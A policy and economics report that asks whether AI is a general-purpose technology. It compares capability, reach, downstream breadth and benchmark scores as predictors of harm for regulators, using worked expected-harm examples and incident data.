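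Goldfarb and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in job postings, because a firm that plans to use a new technology has to hire people who understand it. Patents record invention but provide little information about adoption, and citation-based measures need about ten years of data. The postings came from more than 40,000 online job boards between 2010 and 2019 and covered 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging. The researchers measured pervasive use by how evenly the postings for a technology were spread across industries. They used the number and share of research jobs as a proxy for continued improvement, and the spread of those jobs across industries as a proxy for complementary invention.

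In 2019 machine learning had the most research job postings, and they were spread more evenly across industries than those of any other technology. For all job postings, it ranked fifth in how evenly they were spread, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and an approach to building business software. The measures based on job postings also helped predict patents five years later, even after allowing for earlier patents.

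These results give only a ranking, since nobody knows what score a general-purpose technology should get. They also changed quickly. The same test would have missed machine learning in 2010, when few industries used it. Natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT in 2022, was the weakest candidate among six related data technologies in 2019.

Another approach is to ask which jobs AI could affect. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did this for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Using a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks, they had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% could have at least half affected.

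"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that a language model could greatly speed up about 15% of tasks alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on top of it. If that is right, most of the potential depends on what other people invent to complement the model. These estimates are judgments about what could happen, made before most real use.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) checked such forecasts against how people used AI. They analysed 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 and had a language model match each one to a list of 332 work activities. People mostly used Copilot to find, write and explain information, and since most occupations involve some of that, it was relevant to jobs in every part of the economy. Uses also became more varied, with the number of activities that accounted for three-quarters of what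 users wanted rising from 20 in the first month to 28 in the last.

The scores for each occupation had a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' forecasts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is impressive for a forecast made so early. But the data show only that AI is applicable to many jobs, not that employers have adopted it, because a conversation about writing a letter looks much the same whether the user is a secretary at work or a student at home. Conversations were also matched only roughly to activities, as two people labelling the same conversation often disagreed.

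In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a 2025 paper for the OECD, Calvino, Haerle and Liu reviewed the early evidence and added some analysis of their own. They concluded that generative AI appears to meet all three of the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology, though productivity gains may take time. The evidence for many uses and rapid improvement is strong, but the case for complementary invention relies more on indirect evidence from patents, job postings and forecasts.

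### Is AI one technology or a system?

*Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) argues that economists have put AI in the wrong category. It accepts that AI has many uses but denies that it was widely used. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning, about half the share that were doing so with customer touchscreens and kiosks. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of postings in the information sector and 0.1% in construction.

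They also object that AI does not improve as a single thing. Progress comes from algorithms, chips and data together, and customers want different improvements. Carmakers want fast chips that use little power, while hospitals want algorithms that doctors can understand. They think the standard account of complementary invention leaves out part of what AI does. Electricity made it worthwhile to invent the washing machine, but AI can take part in the inventing, for instance by searching for new drugs. AI also has close substitutes, because most firms that lost it could go back to older software or to people.

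Vannuccini and Prytkova would rather call AI a large technical system, like a railway or a telephone network. The historian Thomas Hughes developed this concept to describe equipment, companies and rules that grow up together. It draws attention to the firms that build the system and to whichever component is holding back the rest. In Hughes's account, a system also gains momentum as it grows, which makes it hard to steer. A regulator who took this view would watch the supply of chips and data as well as the models, and would try to act early. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Vannuccini and Prytkova, and add that AI's pervasiveness is particularly hard to measure because people can embed it in so many other technologies.

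Some of these objections are weaker now than when they were made. The adoption figures predate ChatGPT, and by late 2024 nearly 40% of Americans reported using generative AI in a survey that Tomlinson and colleagues cite. The Census survey counted firms rather than people, though, so the two figures don't measure the same change. Vannuccini and Prytkova also described neural networks as tied to the task they perform, which was true of most of them in 2021 but doesn't fit foundation models. The argument from substitutes would have ruled out electricity as a general-purpose technology in 1890, when gas could light a street and steam could drive a factory.

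AI may be both a general-purpose technology and a large technical system. Electricity belongs in both categories, since Vannuccini and Prytkova's examples of large technical systems include energy supply. Goldfarb and colleagues found that machine learning overlapped heavily with five other data technologies, and concluded that the whole cluster was the likely general-purpose technology. In 2019, 54% of job postings that mentioned natural language processing also mentioned machine learning. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats AI as both a general-purpose technology and infrastructure. Either way, a rule that covers only models will miss chips and data.

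Rogers and Luccioni are sceptical that language models are a general-purpose technology. They say it is hard to call large language models a single generic technology when nobody has agreed on what one is. The definition they propose covers models that can generate text, have learned from about a billion tokens or more, and transfer what they have learned to other tasks. This includes GPT-4 and BERT, but also much older programs that predict the next word by counting which words tend to follow one another. Rogers and Luccioni add that language models are not widely used in most economic activities and depend on scarce chips and specialists, and that it is too early to judge their spillovers. They attribute ChatGPT's sudden popularity mainly to its simple interface, since similar models were already available to programmers.

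Their first objection is the weakest. They acknowledge that the models meeting their definition are, in practice, mostly transformers. The transformer is at least as recognisable a technology as electricity, a word that covers batteries, power grids and motors. The adoption studies they cite date from 2018 to 2021 and so cannot show how widely people were using language models in 2024. ChatGPT's interface arguably counts against them too. It was a cheap addition that made an existing technology useful to millions more people, which is much like what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant by complementary invention, even if in this case it came from the producer.

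Their claims about spillovers are better supported. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, June 2026) still described generative AI's effect on labour productivity as uncertain.

### From a technology to a single model

Even if every economist agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology, a regulator would not know how to treat a particular model, because a product that uses a general-purpose technology may not be general-purpose itself. The motor in a washing machine, for example, is not general-purpose even though electricity is.

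A regulator may have only weeks to classify a new model, and most of the economists' criteria are of little help that early. Hötte and colleagues cite research that found delays of up to 42 years before technologies such as electricity came into wide use.

| Criterion | For a technology, over decades | For one model, at release |
|---|---|---|
| Single, recognisable technology | Open to dispute | Easy to establish, since a model is a particular set of weights |
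| Wide use | Share of the economy that uses it | Unknown |
| Many uses | Uses that people have found | Testable, as tasks the model can do or learn |
| Continued improvement | Rising quality and falling cost | Does not apply to fixed weights |
| Complementary invention | Inventions that build on it | Unknown, though access, licence and price give some indication |
| Spillovers | Effects on the wider economy | Unknown |

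Continued improvement is the feature a single model most clearly lacks, because it happens across a series of models or the field as a whole. Alibaba can release a better model than Qwen2.5-7B, and developers can fine-tune their copies, but the original file will never change.

The "many uses" criterion carries over best to a model, but covers only potential uses. The regulator has to assess the model's repurposability, or what people could do with it, rather than what they have done with the technology. The regulator can measure downstream breadth later, when there are adapted versions to count, and could then calculate an index of how widely their uses vary.

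Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and colleagues tried this in 2022, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act. They defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can do "a range of distinct tasks", either as it stands or after being adapted, including some that nobody deliberately trained it to do. People choose the tasks of such a system after it has been trained, whereas developers of a fixed-purpose system choose them beforehand.

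The definition departs from economics by counting tasks rather than sectors. An economist might be impressed by an image classifier used in hospitals, farms and airports, but under this definition it has a fixed purpose because it does one kind of task in all of them. A voice assistant assembled from separate narrow models would also fall outside the definition. BERT, which the European capability test excludes, would qualify because engineers adapted it to many tasks that were not part of its original training, and Qwen2.5-7B and Mythos Preview would qualify too. The definition separates all three from narrow tools, but it sets no minimum level of performance and gives no way to tell which of them matters most.

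It was still more precise than the EU Council's 2022 draft law, which covered systems intended for "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or translating. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warn that this definition might have included methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45% of European start-ups thought their systems met the draft definition, and 13% were unsure.

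Uuk and colleagues then ask how an official could apply a definition based on distinct tasks. One proposal would have set the threshold at about ten tasks from an official EU list, but the count depends on how finely the list divides up work. The US occupational database has about 19,500 tasks at one level of detail and some 300 activities at another, and at the finer level "recommending" economic policies and "advising on" them are two separate tasks. A count also needs some standard of performance, because a crude autocomplete program can in theory write a whole report, though very badly. To apply that standard, officials would again need benchmarks.

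Another method is to look for emergence, meaning abilities that appear as developers train larger models on more data. Officials could not rely on it, because nobody can be sure in advance which abilities will appear, and failing to find any doesn't prove that the model has none.

The method closest to the economists' idea measures adaptability, or how easily a model takes on a new task. Uuk and colleagues suggest testing how well it performs with few or no examples. They mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Its developer had given the model a single purpose but had not made it any harder to repurpose, and players found that with the right prompts they could use the game for anything GPT-3 could do.

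A regulator could run such a test within weeks. Evaluators might pick twenty tasks that the developer had not planned for, allow a small fixed budget for examples and fine-tuning, and record how many tasks the model learned to do to a useful standard. For a closed model, they would use only the adaptation methods that the developer offers to outsiders. But the strongest models increasingly do new tasks without adaptation, as Uuk and colleagues expected, and for those models the test would measure much the same thing as a broad test of capability.

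Evaluating a model at release would also not predict its uptake. Evaluators would probably have classed both K2-Horizon-375B and GLM-5.3 as general-purpose then, but that classification would not have indicated that users would download one hundreds of times as often as the other.

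## Where the two views disagree about risk

Nobody can predict how widely a model will be used, and how much this matters depends on how AI causes harm. If the main danger is an attack that no earlier model could carry out, one malicious user may be enough, and regulators should watch capability. If the main danger is ordinary mistakes repeated across thousands of products, breadth of use matters more.

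AI companies already have a similar disagreement about when a model's hacking ability calls for extra safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their thresholds. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would be expected to add. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing DeepMind's.

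### Expected harm as a sum over uses

Both views fit into one formula. Risk managers in many industries multiply how often something could go wrong by the chance that it does and the damage that follows, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do the same for AI. For a model with *n* uses,

expected harm = *N*₁*p*₁*h*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂*h*₂ + … + *N*ₙ*p*ₙ*h*ₙ

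where *N* is the number of occasions in a year on which a use could cause harm, *p* is the chance of harm on each occasion, and *h* is how severe the harm is. Anterola and colleagues also subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, so that a model doesn't get the blame for attacks that criminals would have managed anyway.

Reach mainly affects *N*, since twice as many people asking the same questions means twice as many chances of a bad answer. Downstream breadth adds terms to the sum, because every new use has its own *N*, *p* and *h*. The developer would never have allowed some of these uses, such as fine-tuning an image model to make fake nudes of real people. Breadth can also raise *h* if a fault in one model stops many products at once and their customers have no alternative.

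Greater capability can raise or lower *p*. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the chance of an accident. It also raises a criminal's chance of success, often by a lot, because an attack usually has several steps that must all work. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. An attacker with alternative methods, however, needs only one of them to work. If a phishing email gets into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 20% of the time, someone who can try both has a 44% chance, assuming the two are independent. A model with a wider range of skills can therefore be more dangerous even if it isn't better at any one of them.

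The terms are hard to separate in practice. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which would raise *N* and *h* as well as *p*. The chance of harm also depends on where and how a model is used. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of a school that deploys a model without age-appropriate settings.

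In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) show how much risk can depend on how often a model is used. They tested chatbots on conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts. One of OpenAI's models and one of Anthropic's both fell short of a good answer 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. After also allowing for severity and for how poor the answers were, they estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times as great. This figure is calculated from estimated usage and doesn't show that any teenager came to harm.

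### An invented example with three kinds of harm

Suppose one company sells a strong model only to vetted customers, and another gives away a weaker model that becomes popular.

| | Strong model | Popular model |
|---|---|---|
| People who use it directly | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Products built on it | 20 | 2,000 |
| Harmful mistakes per million answers | 10 | 50 |
| Chance of completing each step of an attack | 80% | 10% |

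Each person asks 1,000 questions a year, and a harmful mistake costs $50 on average. The strong model gives 100 million answers and makes 1,000 such mistakes, which cost $50,000. The popular model gives 10 billion answers and makes 500,000 mistakes, which cost $25 million. The popular model's total is 500 times higher because it gives 100 times as many answers and its error rate is five times as high. A regulator who assumed that the more capable model did more harm would be wrong in this case.

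Suppose an attack on a power grid has five steps, does $10 billion of damage, and is impossible without AI. Because of vetting, someone attempts it with the strong model only once every ten years, while people attempt it with the popular model 100 times a year. Each attempt has a 0.8⁵ chance of success with the strong model, or 33%, and a 0.1⁵ chance with the popular one, or one in 100,000. Expected harm is therefore $328 million a year from the strong model and $10 million from the popular one, despite the popular model's thousandfold lead in attempts. If someone leaked the strong model's weights and attempts with it also rose to 100 a year, its expected harm would be $328 billion a year. Restricting access therefore prevents far more expected harm when a model has a substantial chance of completing the attack.

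The last kind of harm comes from a shared fault. Each model has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that stops every product built on it for a day. When the strong model's 20 products stop, their customers switch to competitors, and the loss is $100,000 per product. When the popular model's 2,000 products stop, many of their competitors stop too, and the loss is $1 million per product. Expected harm is $20,000 a year from the strong model and $20 million a year from the popular one.

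If those 2,000 products had separate flaws, each with the same 1% chance of causing a failure in a given year, an average of 20 would still fail each year. But they would rarely fail together, so the expected loss would be only about $2 million. Sharing a model leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but makes each one more expensive. It also concentrates the losses, with no loss in most years and $2 billion in a bad one.

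| Kind of harm | Strong model | Popular model | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small mistakes | $50,000 | $25 million | Reach |
| Catastrophic attack | $328 million | $10 million | Capability |
| Shared flaw | $20,000 | $20 million | Downstream breadth |

The strong model is more dangerous overall, with expected harm of $328 million a year against $55 million for the popular model. But if the attack did $1 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, the totals would be $33 million and $46 million, and the popular model would be more dangerous. Much of the disagreement about which measure to use is therefore about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, the questions on which the evidence is thinnest.

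Shared flaws are a realistic worry because over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. It is less clear that products built on the same model would fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably increased this tendency. The results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed and depended on how engineers had adapted it. The number of products built on a model is best read as an upper limit on how many a single flaw could affect.

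A shared model can cause harm without malfunctioning. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when several decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would have used alone. Testing the model by itself would not detect this harm.

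Some harms don't fit the formula. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse effects such as labour market disruption, where there may be no particular occasion when the harm happened.

### The timing problem

Heim and Koessler reject the number of users as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because a model has no reach or downstream breadth before its release. They suggest that regulators could later combine the number of users with training compute to catch the most widely used models. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), capability is a better proxy for risk than training compute among the measures available early, while direct estimates of risk are still highly unreliable.

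The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that there is no practical way to withdraw open weights once they are released, so waiting to see how people use an open-weight model would be risky. A regulator who thinks breadth matters would therefore need to estimate before release how easily the model could be repurposed.

Besides the cost of fine-tuning the model for new tasks, the estimate could draw on the developer's earlier models and on the model's licence, languages, and input and output types. A model that handles text, images and sound has more possible uses than one limited to text. Researchers already collect some of this information. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, four annotators recorded details including models' input and output types, their languages, and whether users had to request access. The study also found that licences that list forbidden uses are replacing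 those that allow any use. Such a licence might deter a hospital or a bank, but a fraudster would ignore it, so the licence predicts lawful uses better than criminal ones.

It is unclear how well such an estimate would work. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 66,909 models on Hugging Face were popular from features such as file size and documentation. Given one model from the top 10% by downloads and one from the bottom 80%, their best method ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time. But when used to label each model as popular or not, it found only 44% of the popular ones, and 39% of those it labelled popular were not.

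Even this probably overstates what a regulator could do at release. The most useful feature was the length of the documentation, which Wu and colleagues measured on the same day as the model's downloads. Developers may write more about a model because it has become popular, and they could easily write less if a long description brought legal duties. Wu and colleagues also left out models less than 180 days old, because the popularity of such models might not have settled.

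Forecasts improve once a model is out. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tracked how many fine-tuned versions a model gathers, using a formula that describes how scientific papers gather citations. Its three parameters are how soon interest peaks, how long it lasts, and how attractive the model is compared with others. The curve fits most models well but misses sudden jumps in some. Early data can also mislead badly. From 20 days of downloads, Bhandari and colleagues projected that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion within 75 days. That would take an average of 17 million a day, whereas the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gets under 700,000 a month.

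### A fair test of the predictors

No published study appears to have tested whether capability, repurposability, downstream breadth or reach best predicts harm. Trout and colleagues come closest, combining public incident reports, lawsuits and company disclosures into one index and several measures of AI use into another. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose almost fourfold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But these figures cover the whole industry, so a regulator can't use them to decide which models to watch. Trout and colleagues also warn that the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies blocked.

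A fair test would begin with a list of models chosen without regard to what happened after their release. It might include 300 open and closed foundation models from 2023 and 2024. A simple random sample would contain very few widely adapted models, since Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of fine-tuned versions. Researchers should therefore include extra models from the major developers and adjust the results to compensate.

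They would then add up the harm each model caused over two years, weighted by severity and including harm from its adapted versions. The total has to include harm to people who never used the model. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that most of the 499 incidents they studied harmed someone other than the user. Small mistakes, shared failures and serious attacks should have separate totals, because the best predictor of each may differ.

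Incident reports alone would not be enough, so the researchers would also need surveys and data from the companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cautions that its counts depend on who publishes and can't be used to estimate how risky a company's products are. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. The researchers could also borrow two corrections from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which adjusts for late reports and uses Google Trends to allow for changes in public attention.

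Researchers should test the predictors of harm twice. At release, they would compare capability scores, training compute and estimated repurposability. Six months later, they would add downstream breadth and reach, and predict only the harm that came after that date. Counting adapted versions at the end of the two years would give breadth an unfair advantage, because the count would include versions that nobody could have known about when the prediction had to be made.

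Comparing models with the same number of users controls for popularity and shows which are more dangerous per user, but it hides any harm that a capable model does by attracting more users. The study should report both this comparison, which is needed to explain the harm, and the total harm, which a regulator needs to predict when deciding which models to oversee.

Finally, the researchers should test each predictor on models they didn't use to fit it. They should leave out whole families at a time, since one version of Qwen is likely to resemble the next. Wu and colleagues found that their method did noticeably worse when they trained it on one group of models and applied it to another. A simple way to score the predictors is to suppose that a regulator can oversee only 30 of the 300 models, and measure what share of the harm came from the 30 that each predictor ranks highest.

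Even this test would reveal little about catastrophes. In the invented example, the strong model causes one about every thirty years, so a two-year study would probably record only its small mistakes and make it look far safer than the popular model. If 100 models each went a year without a catastrophe, the results would still be consistent with a 3% annual risk for each. For this kind of harm, regulators have to rely on tests of what a model can do and on risk models like that of Murray and colleagues, who acknowledge that there is too little data on actual harm to validate them properly.

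## What benchmark scores reveal about risk

Most benchmarks measure useful work, such as answering science questions or repairing software. A high score is a warning sign only if models that are good at useful work also tend to be good at dangerous work. There is strong evidence that they do, but much less that a score can predict how much harm a model will cause once people are using it.

### Reducing many benchmarks to a few factors

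Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, measures how much of the variation between models the benchmarks share. Suppose four models take a science test and a coding test:

| Model | Science | Coding | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | −1.90 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 70% | 0 | 0.63 |
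| C | 60% | 50% | 0 | −0.63 |
| D | 80% | 90% | 1.90 | 0 |

The analyst begins by putting both tests on the same scale, subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Model D's 80% in science becomes 1.34, and so does its 90% in coding. Next, the analyst looks for the weighted sum of the two results that spreads the models out most. Here it is

first component = (science + coding) / √2

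Each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The first component has a variance of 1.8, so it explains 90% of the variation between the models. The second component, (coding − science) / √2, explains the other 10% and shows whether a model is better at coding than at science.

The first component, naturally read as general capability, can leave out differences that matter for risk even when it explains 90% of the variation. For example, models B and C tie on it, but B is 20 points better at coding, which is relevant to the risk of hacking.

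Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to 77 language models and eight benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three components explained about 97% of the variation.

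The 77 models came from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Within a family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

first component ≈ *a* + *b* × log(training compute)

The values of *a* and *b* differ between model families because some developers get more capability out of the same amount of training compute. This is a weakness of any rule based on training compute alone, such as the EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP. Ruan and colleagues call their formula an observational scaling law because they fitted it to existing models instead of training new ones.

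"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reports that three numbers account for about 97% of the variation in models' scores on eight benchmarks. Its most useful result for judging risk is an accurate forecast, based only on models weaker than GPT-3.5, of how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps. Programming ability mattered most in that forecast. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models also followed smooth curves, which researchers could have predicted from small ones. A regulator might therefore get some warning of a dangerous ability before any model has it. But none of the eight benchmarks tested hacking or persuasion, so the 97% figure doesn't show that three numbers would capture those abilities too.

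### A proposed score for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Act leaves the method of measurement open. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest using the first principal component in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre. They propose six benchmarks:

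- MMLU-Pro, on academic knowledge
- GPQA Diamond, on science
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises
- 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified
- a shortened version of MLE-bench, on machine-learning engineering

The chosen benchmarks are public, widely accepted and fairly cheap to run. As a rough guide, each should cost no more than $1,000 or take one skilled person no more than three days.

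To demonstrate the method, they ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks. The first component gave the four almost equal weight, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. With each result written as a fraction, the formula is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The multipliers are less equal than the weights because models' results are more spread out on some tests than on others. GPT-4o's results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which gives a score of 0.98, or 0.99 without rounding. Hobbhahn and colleagues used this score as an example threshold. The choice of GPT-4o was arbitrary, and they say OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. Nine of the 33 models reached the threshold. Below it, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52 and the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.17.

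To save money, evaluators would test in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no more tests. The others would be tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would go on to the remaining tests, including the expensive engineering tasks. These percentages are also illustrative. Testing in this order could exclude a model built for coding at the first stage because of its weak general knowledge, before anyone had tested its coding.

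The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. But small changes in score matter most for models near a legal threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have put it above GPT-4o.

Faulty tests can distort scores more than a poor choice of weights. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, has a listed score of 73.3% on the hardest MATH questions, just above o1-preview. That score is also almost certainly wrong, and may be one of the few missing values that the researchers filled with estimates. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and warn that it may contain other faults. A regulator would need to find those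 faults before using such scores to assign legal duties.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. They would retire a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum score. As the best models improved, the threshold would rise and older models would drop out of the category, because the Act's definition compares models with the most advanced ones. But a model that could help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

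They also acknowledge that nobody has fully established what the components mean, and that the results depend on which models and benchmarks are analysed. In their example, the first three components explained 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation, so the first was less dominant than in Ruan and colleagues' data. They leave open whether the score is suitable for identifying systemic risk, as opposed to high-impact capabilities.

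### Dangerous knowledge and general capability

The best direct evidence that general scores track dangerous knowledge comes from *Safetywashing* (2024). Ren, Basart and colleagues used principal component analysis to calculate a general capability score for each chat model from 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared these scores with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

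Models that were more capable in general also scored higher on these subjects. The rank correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. The average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 0.68. The link is strong, although part of that difference arises because a score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than a score from a single test.

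Benchmark scores are a limited guide to risk. A model can answer questions about viruses without being able to guide someone through making one. The models also varied widely in size, from half a billion weights to more than a hundred times as many. Among models of similar ability, general scores would probably be a worse guide to which one knows more about weapons, just as height predicts basketball skill less well among professional players than in the whole population.

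More recent results fit the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

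Hacking ability does not track general capability exactly, though. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the best open-weight model does about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mozilla estimated the gap for open models in general at about four months. The methods differ, but the estimates suggest that a regulator relying on general scores might slightly overestimate how well open models can hack.

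### Saturated tests and real work

Scores become less informative as models approach the maximum. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as Latent Space reported. A regulator that updated its benchmarks every six months would have done so only twice in those 14 months.

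A saturated test can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it can't show which of the strongest is most capable or how far the next one has advanced. The proposed EU score would also saturate, since a model with perfect results on the four benchmarks in the example would score 4.90, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 by February 2025. Good replacement benchmarks are scarce. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had recently reviewed, it verified only one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

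Evaluators who use harder tasks face similar problems. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked at skills relevant to AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these skills were also becoming harder to measure.

Combining benchmarks also hides differences. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points lower on software engineering. It led overall partly because of its record score in mathematics. If software engineering is a better guide than mathematics to what a hacker could do with a model, the overall index ranks these two in the wrong order for hacking risk.

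Epoch AI also tests models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that on every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two scored almost the same on the index. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

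The gap may partly reflect the choice of tasks. An earlier round in October used only 11 tasks, and in a test of that size, 17 points is less than two tasks. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, had a different winner. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Each model may be better at different kinds of work.

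*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why models often do better on benchmarks than in practice. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for particular tests. Designers also often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, so a rising score shows progress but not whether a model can do a person's job.

This is only partly reassuring, because a model that is mediocre at office work could still be very good at hacking. Judging a research plan takes experience, but a hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. In that respect, breaking into a computer is more like a benchmark task than like office work.

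### What benchmarks missed in incidents involving children

Reported harms can also show what benchmark scores miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* collects 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from a monitor run by the OECD. For each incident, it records the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the one failure most directly responsible. Two team members coded most of the incidents independently and then resolved their disagreements.

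| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How an organisation deployed, supervised or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Deliberate or improper use | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Three of the incidents involved harms that an ordinary benchmark would miss. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photos of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls pictured had never used the app, so no test of how it treated its users could have protected them.

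In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. Evaluators usually check a chatbot's replies one at a time. In a long relationship, every reply might pass while the user becomes increasingly dependent on the chatbot.

In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Researchers counted this as a model failure, but the mistake would have done little harm if someone had checked the image before the police responded. An accuracy test would have measured how often the detector made such mistakes, but not how the school would respond to them.

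Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue more broadly in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test general-purpose systems as if every user were a typical adult. A tester may recognise a manipulative message that a child or an older person with declining memory would believe. The harm from a mistake also depends on the user's authority. If a chatbot invents a fact, a student who believes it might lose marks, but a manager might approve a large payment.

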